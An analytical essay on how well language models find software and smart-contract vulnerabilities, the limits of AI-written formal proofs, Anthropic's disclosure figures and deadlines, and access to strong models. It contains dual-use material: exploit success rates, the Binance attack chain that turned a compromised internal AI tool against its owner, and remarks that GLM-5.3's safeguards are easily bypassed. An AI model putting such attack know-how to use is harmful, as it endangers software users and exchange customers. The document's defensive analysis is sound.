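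The results look different by type of code. Some of these counts follow by subtraction from Mansouri's totals:

| Code | Audits | Serious faults | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 6 | 22 | 16 |
| Move, on Sui | 1 | 28 | 9 |
| TON, another blockchain | 1 | 11 | 7 |

Mansouri emphasises severity. The agents caught 17 of the 22 critical and high faults but only 15 of the 39 medium ones, and the faults they missed tended to be in business logic and accounting. But 19 of the 29 faults that no agent found were in the Move project, and at least 14 of those were medium, since only five of the 29 were rated higher. The agents may be weak on medium faults or weak on Move, or this one project may have been unusually hard. The totals are not enough to tell which. In June the agents had found only 3 of the 28 Move faults, so they have improved on these.

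Grading against the auditors' reports makes the auditors perfect by definition. The agents also found 16 serious faults that the auditors had missed, 2 of them high and 14 medium. So of the 48 serious faults that the agents found, the auditors had found 32, or two-thirds, while the agents found just over half of the auditors' 61. The capture-recapture formula gives

*N* = 61 × 48 / 32 ≈ 92

faults in total, which would leave about 15 that nobody found. This comparison pools every agent that Dedaub tried, and the auditors had worked without AI, as they no longer do. Dedaub sells audits, so the conclusion that AI alone is not enough suits its business. Publishing 16 faults that its own auditors had missed does not.

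Mansouri points out that a bounty hunter needs only one serious fault in any project, while an auditor has to find all of them in a particular one. Attackers and defenders differ in the same way. The Solidity projects had nearly four serious faults each. If an agent finds each of four faults independently with probability *p* = 0.45, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ ≈ 0.91,

and its chance of finding all four is *p*⁴ ≈ 0.04. That looks terrible for defenders, but they can search first and repair what they find. An attacker then needs a fault that the defender's agent missed. If the two searches are independent, the attacker's chance of finding one is

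1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))⁴ ≈ 0.68.

If both sides use the same model and it always finds the same faults, the attacker will find nothing the defender missed. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much two searches overlap. Dedaub ran each agent only once, so it cannot tell how much its results vary. The duplicates in Sui's bug bounty suggest a large overlap, but different models seem to overlap less. When GitHub tested AI reviewers on 219 proposed code changes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 per cent of the critical bugs, while the best single-model set-up at the same cost caught 61.3 per cent (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026). A defender who has searched with one model is therefore still somewhat exposed to an attacker who uses another.

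### Finding a fault without knowing the rule

Anthropic's December study of logic bugs used 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026, nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png and four in two compression programs. The model received the unrepaired code and wrote inputs meant to trigger the bug. The grader ran each input on the code before and after the repair and counted the bug as found if the results differed, instead of using auditors' reports as an answer key. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run.

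The researchers tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5. In code review, an agent reads the program, forms suspicions and tests them. In an informal proof, the model argues that the code is correct, without a proof checker, and can find a bug where the argument breaks down. The other two methods were fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and has a solver look for an input that meets them. Help Net Security reports these results:

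| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the solver's engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

"The rule" is the property that the bug violates. In Alice's transfer, the rule is that the total number of coins must stay the same. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) explains that fuzzers are good at finding crashes but miss bugs that don't stop the program from running. An access-control bug, for example, may let the wrong user in without causing a crash. The poor results for fuzzing also suggest that the other methods did not succeed through lucky guesses.

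An output is wrong only relative to a rule. If *f*(*x*) is the program's output for input *x*, the search is for an *x* such that

*R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is false,

where *R* is the rule. A model that has *R* can test every suspicion against it. A model without *R* must first work it out from the code, and the code is faulty. With the rule about the total, a model that looks at Alice's transfer only has to try unusual pairs of accounts, and sending coins to oneself is an obvious one. Without it, the model has to think of the total as something worth checking.

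Researchers knew of this problem long before language models. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, by Engler, Chen and colleagues, called not knowing a system's rules a major obstacle to finding its errors. Seth Hallem, later one of Blackshear's guests, was a co-author. The researchers inferred programmers' beliefs from the code and looked for contradictions. If one line uses a reference as if it points to something and the next line checks whether it points to nothing, at least one line is suspect. This method works only when the code contradicts itself, but a language model can also draw on names, comments and its knowledge of what an image library is for.

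The rise from 11 to 20 probably overstates how much a specification would help a defender. The researchers supplied the rule the code broke, which strongly hinted at where to look. A team that writes fifty rules doesn't know which one its code breaks, so the model would have to check them all. The result supports some of Radoi's caution about publishing specifications, since a rule the team has published but not yet proved could help an attacker just as much.

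Nicholas Carlini, whose file-by-file searches Blackshear had cited in April, co-wrote the study. Anthropic concluded that the simplest methods worked best, which fits Blackshear's hunch that a plain request to a capable model might eventually match elaborate systems. But the study compared code review mainly with older techniques, and Dedaub's best pipeline still beat a single prompt by 15 points.

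### Better models or better memories?

The researchers also gave nine Claude models the code-review task without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one of the 21 bugs. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. However, newer models have more recent training data, which may include information about the bugs.

To check this, the team asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 remembered none. Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three, but it claimed about as often to remember bugs the researchers had made up. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven newer ones.

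There were nine bugs that no model recognised. Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 one and Mythos 5.2 five, so the improvement persists without apparent help from memory. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other twelve. Memory may account for some of that higher rate, but those twelve bugs also seem to have been easier, because Opus 4.5 found four of them without remembering any. Nine bugs are a small sample, and training may leave traces that a direct question doesn't reveal. Even so, going from none to five in about 14 months is fast progress on a kind of bug that general-purpose analysers like Infer weren't built to find.

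### Missing from the scores

EVMbench gives no credit for finding a bug that nobody had found before. OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether an extra report is a real discovery or a false positive. This could leave many real bugs uncounted. The runs in Anthropic's study found 316 distinct bugs besides the 21, all in old versions of the four programs. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model checked the bugs, so some of the 127 may be false positives. None of these lists would include a kind of bug that neither people nor models have thought of.

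An agent that reported every line of code as faulty would get full marks on EVMbench. In practice, someone has to check the reports. In a study of networking software by the security firm Forescout, automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 candidates. Validation took another 80 hours and confirmed 99, or about 48 minutes of checking per real fault. In an earlier project, Anthropic had three experts review each high-priority bug, for an average of an hour per bug, and discarded it if any of them was unsure.

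Models also misjudge how serious a fault is. Claude Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published vulnerabilities critical, but outside reviewers and maintainers upheld only one of those ratings, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). In one case, an attacker would have needed to already hold a privileged internal credential. Source code often doesn't show who holds such credentials, so a model that sees only the code has little basis for judging how serious the fault is.

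The tests also leave out live defences. In an Anthropic test that began with known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 produced two. But the test omitted the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over part of the program, so the success rate against a complete browser would be lower. Similarly, EVMbench's private blockchain has no team that might notice an attack and pause the contract. This omission matters less than the missing sandbox, because an attack on a smart contract can be over before anyone reacts.

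## Proofs of software written by language models

Hallem's case for proof was that no amount of fuzzing can rule out what the next model might find. Suppose a fuzzer runs a program on *N* random inputs and none of them makes it crash. If a fraction *p* of all possible inputs would crash the program, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* is greater than about

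3 / *N*.

After 100 million runs without a crash, one input in 33 million could still cause one, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Nobody can test every input either, because the number of different files smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

A proof covers every input in its range. If it is valid and its assumptions hold, an attacker cannot find a fault that it excludes, however good their tools become. The Move Prover gives guarantees of this kind for Move, a language designed with verification in mind. But many of the libraries that browsers, phones and servers share are written in C, where one wrong calculation can overwrite unrelated memory.

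### From fuzz test to theorem

Anthropic's October project with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification, dealt with libraries that nobody had designed for proof. Anthropic started from the premise that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. It took the properties to prove from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software continuously. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more small test programs, which serve as entry points for the fuzzer. A toy version for an image library might look like this:

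```
fuzz_test(data, size):
    image = decode(data, size)
    if image != NULL:
        assert(image.width <= MAX_WIDTH)
        release(image)
```

A fuzzer runs this on one input at a time. Claude turned such tests into statements about every possible input. If *P* is the compiled program, containing both the test and the library, the statement is roughly

for every input *d* smaller than 64 MB, *P* run on *d* exits normally.

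A normal exit means no crash, no failed assertion and no memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data. Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant with a small kernel that checks every step. It completed proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

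*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. The kernel has checked the proofs, so nobody needs to read them, but people do have to read the 239 statements and the definitions behind them.

Those definitions limit what the proofs guarantee. The proofs cover machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, so a compiler error cannot introduce a fault after the proof. But most laptops and phones use other processors. A compiler produces different instructions for those, and some libraries include separate fast routines for each type of processor. For someone running such a library on an ordinary laptop, the proof is strong evidence that the source code is sound, but it does not guarantee that the copy on that machine is correct.

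Anthropic also modelled the behaviour of Linux, gave each program a fixed amount of memory and assumed that it runs in a single thread. Because of the single-thread assumption, the proofs do not cover data races, the faults that RacerD detects. An entry point exercises only the parts of a library that its test calls, so the proofs give no assurance about other parts that an application might use.

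### Where the proofs got stuck

As with Alice's transfer, a failed proof can reveal a bug. Imagine a decompressor that writes its output in pieces and keeps a counter, `left`, of the bytes that still fit:

```
write(piece)
left = left - length(piece)
```

If two bytes are left and the piece has three, the counter should become −1. A 32-bit counter that cannot hold negative numbers wraps round to 4,294,967,295 instead, and the program goes on writing far beyond its buffer. To prove that every write stays inside the buffer, Claude would have to show that

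length(*piece*) ≤ *left*

before each write. If nothing in the code ensures this, the proof cannot go through, and the case that blocks it is also a recipe for a malicious file.

One of the actual bugs was a counter of this kind, which could cause an out-of-bounds write during decompression. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* puts the number of hidden bugs in the hundreds and lists several others, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order in which a program handled its files. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers seldom try such large inputs because they rely on running many small ones quickly. The proof's range barely included this case, and a bug that needed a slightly larger file would have fallen outside it.

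Claude also found a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Proving that code cannot crash would not normally expose this kind of error, so Claude probably noticed it while reading the code closely. Attackers can read code this way too. Informal proofs, which no checker verifies, were among the better methods for finding bugs in Anthropic's December study.

Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs, but those proofs protect users only once they have the repaired version. Anthropic released proofs for the entry points that had needed no changes and asked outsiders to check them. It also released the specifications for the entry points that Claude had failed to prove. Radoi keeps his firm's specifications secret from attackers, but here the tests were already public, so the release helps attackers mainly by listing places where Claude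 got stuck, some of which may contain bugs.

One of the fifteen authors is Dino Distefano. A researcher of that name co-founded Monoidics, the start-up behind Infer, and wrote the 2017 guide to Infer's framework with Blackshear. Given the shared name and field, he is very probably the same person, but the byline alone doesn't confirm it. Since Blackshear is not an author, the project is evidence only of Anthropic's interest in his field.

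### Six months of preparation for one review

Trail of Bits, where Blackshear's guest Ben Samuels works, used agents to prepare for an audit of Miden, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Such a machine runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the run was correct, so others don't have to repeat it. The party that runs the program, called the prover, may be dishonest.

Programs on these machines often take a value from the prover and then check it, because checking a value takes less computation than finding it. To divide 84 by 7, a program can accept the answer 12 and confirm that 7 × 12 = 84. If the programmer forgets this check, the prover can supply any number and still get a valid certificate. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports a fault of this general kind in Miden, whose code used a value from the prover without validating it. A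 malicious prover could have forged signatures in the Falcon signature scheme and stolen account holders' money.

Dahlgren credits the discovery to tools that agents had built before the review began. Miden's core library is written in its own assembly language, which had almost no tools. In the six months before the code was ready, Trail of Bits' agents built an editor extension, a decompiler that turns the instructions into more readable code, a static analyser, and a model of the machine in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Claude had a working version of the editor extension within days, while the decompiler took months and over 100 AI-written changes. Claude planned and programmed, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed the results. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random selection of procedures and compared the output with the originals.

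This was hard because most procedures in the language don't declare how many values they take or return, so the decompiler has to infer it. If it fails on one procedure, it also fails on every procedure that calls it. The team settled for handling part of the language correctly.

With the Lean model, the agents also produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, covering a large part of the core library. Each proof rules out a particular kind of error in a particular procedure, as long as the Lean model behaves like the real machine.

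### The program and its model

People often prove theorems about a model of a program and then run different code, which the proofs may not cover. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the Monad blockchain's balance checks that at first covered only a simplified model. The engineers later proved that the actual C++ function was equivalent to that model. They had started from a design document, before any code existed, and within a few weeks they found an error in the design while trying to prove that users could cover their fees. A bug-finding agent that needs to run code could not have been used at that stage.

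Anthropic has the same difficulty with FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a specific language model wrote a specific reply. The system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code. Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match, and someone has to compare them by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

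Even a proof about the program itself leaves out whatever the program runs on. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, from C to Lean and then proved it correct. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and had not expected this to be possible yet. The main theorem, which *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reproduces, amounts to

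decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

for every input *d* under 1 GiB. A fuzzer then ran the library 105 million times. It found no memory fault in the verified code, but it did find a way to crash or stall an archive reader that nobody had verified. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program needs, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts. The theorem was still true, but a user of the library would have been exposed to both faults.

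### A sorted list with nothing in it

The zlib theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't prove that the AI's version makes data any smaller. That version also had to pass zlib's tests, which a compressor like this would presumably fail.

The usual illustration of this problem, which came up at Blackshear's April panel, is a program that sorts a list. An obvious specification is that the output is in order:

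*out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*i* + 1] for every *i*.

A program that returns an empty list satisfies it, as does one that loses half the elements and sorts the rest. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input is better, but a program could still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The specification also has to require that each value *v* occurs equally often in both lists:

count(*v*, *out*) = count(*v*, *in*) for every *v*.

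Sorting is one of the simplest programming tasks, yet the first two attempts at specifying it fail. For banking software or a browser, nobody can write down everything users expect, and a missing condition is much harder to notice.

Language models make this objection more pressing because they write specifications as well as proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents at GitHub that study a codebase, decide what to prove and prove it, with almost no human labour. On three codebases they produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are evidence that the agents chose at least some useful properties. The theorem count doesn't show this, because agents could easily prove 1,200 theorems of the "output is in order" type, which would protect nobody.

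June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, described spending millions of dollars on formal verification, after which his firm's own tests found more faults in the verified code. Andronick and Klein's warning carries more weight because they sell verification, while Wilson sells an alternative to it. Verification is also quickly getting cheaper. Inc. Russia, which reports both views, describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar job had taken three specialists five months. At that price, many more teams will order proofs, including some that have never read a specification.

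### Catching a weak specification

Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the problem by proving a simple property. "The program never crashes" means nearly the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser and is hard to get badly wrong. It also rules out the memory errors that let attackers take over a machine. But it doesn't cover every bug. Alice's transfer to herself doesn't crash, and neither did the faulty shift at Cetus, so both programs could satisfy it.

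For richer properties, people can review the specification and leave the proof to the checker. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that reviewing a full cryptographic protocol can require reading a thousand lines of Lean. The company had Claude build a document that puts each Lean statement beside its English equivalent, and its staff found the review much less work than checking every argument in the original paper. An expert can manage a thousand lines, but the English column is reassuring only if the reader compares it with the Lean.

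Claude may also be good at writing specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that it produced arguably valid ones for 98.8 per cent of the problems in Clever, a Lean benchmark. They are only "arguably" valid because no checker can decide whether a specification captures what somebody wanted. Clever's problems are also short exercises with a clear English description, which a ten-year-old library seldom has.

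A third precaution is to test the specification on programs that are known to be wrong. If a broken program passes, the specification is too weak. For sorting, with the list 2, 1, 2 as an example:

| Wrong program | Output | In order | In order, same values | In order, same number of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | (nothing) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Drops duplicates | 1, 2 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
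| Returns the list unchanged | 2, 1, 2 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

A machine can generate thousands of incorrect programs by making changes such as deleting a line or replacing a plus with a minus. Deliberately broken code of this sort exposed the flaw in CertiK's Move specification. The method can reveal a gap in a specification only if one of the incorrect programs satisfies it, and random changes to a lending contract may never produce the economic attack that a thief will think of.

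Sometimes an existing program can supply the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system for translating code from Rocq to Lean that automatically generates a theorem any correct translation must satisfy. Nobody has to write the specification by hand, and the method works for large programs as well as small ones. It suits the many changes meant to preserve a program's behaviour, such as moving an old library to a safer language. However, a faithful translation keeps the original's mistakes. A proof of this kind could have caught a limit that changed when the Cetus team moved its code to Sui, but a later translation of the faulty `checked_shlw` would have had to reproduce the wrong limit to pass.

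## Records from the field: faults found, repairs, attacks and access to models

When a model finds a fault in software already in use, as Claude did in those libraries, somebody has to confirm it, tell the maintainers, write a repair and get users to install it. Anthropic published figures on this work in February, May and November 2026. The figures measure different things, so the rise from 500 faults to 5,087 doesn't mean that Anthropic's models became ten times better at finding them.

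### What the figures count

The February figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that all were of high severity and that Anthropic had validated each one. The search prioritised memory corruption. One of the faults, in the image library CGIF, appears only after a very specific sequence of operations, so a fuzzer could run every line and branch of the code without triggering it. Claude had standard tools, including fuzzers, but no specific instructions, Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of the faults had been repaired.

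The May figure was much larger because it included suspicions. Claude Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 candidate faults, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those serious ones. They found that 1,587 were real (90.6 per cent) and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them (62.4 per cent). Anthropic applied the second rate to the whole list:

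6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870 serious faults.

This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as good as the checked ones, which would be wrong if the reviewers started with the most convincing ones.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidates from several Claude models and had reported 5,087 faults in 680 projects. It knew of 629 repairs, so the repaired share was

629 / 5,087 ≈ 12.4 per cent.

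An earlier state of the same dashboard survives in a mailing-list post, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and allows a comparison:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Sent without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired share | 6.1% | 12.4% |

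The share doubled, but the number of reports without a known repair almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic sent maintainers between six and seven new reports for each repair they made in those five months.

### Why so few repairs

The share repaired is probably higher than 12 per cent. Maintainers often ship a repair without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find it by scanning the new code with Claude. The 3,225 unchecked reports may also include false positives, which need no repair. If all of these were false and all 629 repairs belonged to the 1,862 checked reports, the share would be 34 per cent. That case is extreme, since the outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed. But maintainers will never repair some of the confirmed faults, for instance because ordinary users can't reach the code.

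In May, Anthropic also pointed out that most reports were recent and said it expected many more patches soon. That explanation was weaker by November. Even if all 629 repairs were for the 1,596 faults reported by 22 May, 967 of those faults still had no known repair more than five months later. The actual number must be higher, because some of the repairs were surely for faults reported later.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, had found the figures odd from the start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he wrote that almost none of the faults had been patched, and objected to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has partly answered him with a public ledger of 7,349 entries. Each entry is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that describes one fault. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic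 publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, an outsider cannot tell whether an entry describes a real fault. Anthropic also supplies the dates, and some may be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

Part of the delay occurs before maintainers learn of a fault. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report many of the others. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, notes that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else has already discovered it.

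Organisations that repair their own code have done far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Two weeks of its work with Opus 4.6 a few months earlier had turned up 22, according to Ben Asher and colleagues. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, patched over 2,100 faults in its first three weeks. By the same date, open-source maintainers had repaired 97 of the faults Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies assigning their own engineers, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

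Those volunteers were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports, like the slop Blackshear described in Sui's bug bounty. Several told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Serious faults that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, but in May that average could include only finished repairs, so it left out the slow ones.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

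Despite this backlog, Anthropic decided in November to give maintainers less time. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical faults and to 45 for all others, starting with faults reported on 1 January 2027. Anthropic says the old period assumed two people were unlikely to find the same fault within a few months, and it now sees such rediscoveries more often, as happened in Sui's bug bounty in the spring.

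A simple calculation shows what the change trades off. Suppose attackers have an even chance of finding a given fault for themselves within 90 days, and that the chance is the same every day. Within 30 days it is then

1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21.

If maintainers always finish exactly on the deadline, the shorter period reduces the risk from 50 per cent to 21. But when they miss it, Anthropic publishes and every attacker can learn of the fault. If a share *u* of the repairs come too late for the new deadline, though all would have met the old one, the risk becomes

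*u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.21,

which is below 0.5 only while *u* is below about 0.37. The even chance is an invented figure. With a higher one, the shorter deadline could tolerate more late repairs, and with a lower one, fewer.

The record so far suggests that many repairs would be late. At least 61 per cent of the faults reported by 22 May had no known repair by November, though most of those reports had not been independently checked and many concerned minor faults. The old deadline may also have put little pressure on anyone, because Anthropic did not always keep to it. In June, VulnCheck found ten entries in the ledger that had passed 90 days without publication, and another 168 were due to do so within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious faults were still unpublished after the deadline and gave their maintainers another 30 days, until about the middle of December.

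Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, softens the rule. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic includes a candidate patch when it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports. For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, it will negotiate a schedule. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. The period remains seven days for faults that attackers are already exploiting.

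Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown faults in other companies' products, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. The deadline will drop from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Project Zero will treat all faults alike because it believes that a fault's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That may well be true, but severity does affect how much damage they can do with it, which is a reason to set shorter deadlines for the worst faults.

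Attackers can find a fault by comparing the code before and after a patch, then exploit it while many users still run the old version. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes such known faults as more dangerous in some ways than unknown ones. For this reason, Anthropic waits after a patch appears before publishing the full technical details. It is shortening this wait from 45 days to 30, so people who are slow to install updates will have 15 fewer days before the details are public.

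### The largest theft

Attackers do not publish their failures, so they have no equivalent of Anthropic's dashboard, and the public record consists mostly of successful thefts. The largest theft of 2026 did not depend on a fault in a smart contract. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, which is more than twenty times the loss at Drift and possibly the largest financial theft ever.

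Binance's account of the attack starts in June, when an employee who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold and move customers' coins, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with and promoted through a search advertisement. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer who was looking for a new job interviewed with a company that did not exist. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the interviews included a video meeting with the company's supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded malicious code, disguised as a test assignment, onto a work computer.

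On 20 October the attackers used that computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they reached the service that signs transactions and used it to send coins out, bypassing the normal withdrawal process. They moved 233 million XRP, another cryptocurrency, in four minutes, and were still taking coins almost four hours after they started. According to The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*, Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the total and is covering customers' losses itself. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies it.

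The attackers used an AI tool that Binance had installed for its own staff against the company. Bug-finding tests don't measure this use of AI, and the published accounts don't describe a model finding an unknown fault or writing an exploit. A tool that can read files and run commands for many employees is useful to whoever controls it, so a company that adopts one also gives attackers a new target. Formal verification of a smart contract wouldn't have stopped this theft, because Binance's own signing service approved the transfers.

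Like the Drift theft, this one is weak evidence that better code leads thieves to target people instead. An exchange of this kind holds the keys to its customers' coins, so thieves have always had reason to target its employees, however good its code was.

### How would anyone know that an attack used AI?

A blockchain records every transaction a thief makes, but not whether a person or a model planned it. Investigators usually need the attacker's own computers or account records to find out. In November, Google's threat researchers found an exposed server with a framework, which its owners had named exploit_agent, for finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks. The discovery shows that attackers are building such systems, but Infosecurity Magazine's report does not link the server to any particular theft.

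The Chinese company Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, so that anyone could run the model on their own computers. The release is the best natural experiment so far on whether open access to such a model leads to more attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that the model is strong at building complete exploits by itself and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. In one comparison, it produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). One might have expected a wave of attacks by then if the model gave attackers a decisive advantage.

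Lambert is right that if such a warning is correct, events should eventually confirm it. But a month is a short time to wait, since the Binance attackers spent more than four months on one theft. Many victims never learn which tools an attacker used, and those who do may not say so publicly. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse of software security, but hardly any evidence against a gradual shift towards attackers. It also doesn't support claims that AI caused a particular rise in thefts.

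### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic had tried to prevent this by keeping Mythos Preview from the public. In April the model found and exploited previously unknown faults in every major operating system and web browser, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair important software first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names eleven of the first partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. None of the eleven is a crypto company, but the project had about 50 partners by May.

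The argument for restricting access is that everyone can download a public model on the same day, while repairs take weeks or months. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing this kind of model. It could also protect many others at once by starting with the makers of widely used software, since a repair to an operating system reaches everyone who updates it. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity faults. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. It considered the model's false positive rate better than human testers'.

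Smart contracts fit this plan badly. Repairing one contract protects only the people who use it, so a lending service with a few thousand depositors ranks low on any list of critical software, even if it holds a great deal of money. Miller (2026) writes in *Washington Pulls the Plug on Anthropic's Most Powerful AI* that in early June the crypto industry was debating whether the new models would help attackers or defenders. A week later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide over cybersecurity concerns. The order kept the models from defenders as well as attackers until they returned on 1 July.

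Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months. Fasano and colleagues say that comparable models that anyone can download "have now arrived". They still consider the head start valuable because of the faults that Glasswing's partners found during it. Its value depends on how many of those faults the partners repaired in time, but Anthropic's public ledger covers only the open-source work. Most reports in that ledger had no known repair two months after GLM-5.3 came out.

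A commentator at Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should focus on securing their own systems and those of companies. Open weights make this argument much stronger, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Some restrictions can still be useful, though, because a new model may be well ahead of the open ones for several months. Defenders can use that time if they get access early and have people to write the repairs.

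Safeguards on a public Claude model may block some of the work of smart contract auditors, because testing whether a fault is real often means writing an attack. A thief using GLM-5.3 doesn't face those restrictions. This is the best reason to admit vetted defenders faster, especially small firms, since Glasswing's partners already had access.

Security professionals can now apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts Claude's safeguards for legitimate defensive work. Maintainers of critical open-source projects can apply to OSS Scanner, which scans their code for free with Anthropic's strongest models and sends them the findings directly. Eligible open-source maintainers and contributors can also get a free six-month Claude Ultra subscription. But a scan adds to the backlog of a maintainer who already has more reports than they have time to handle, unless the subscription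 or other people also help with the repairs.
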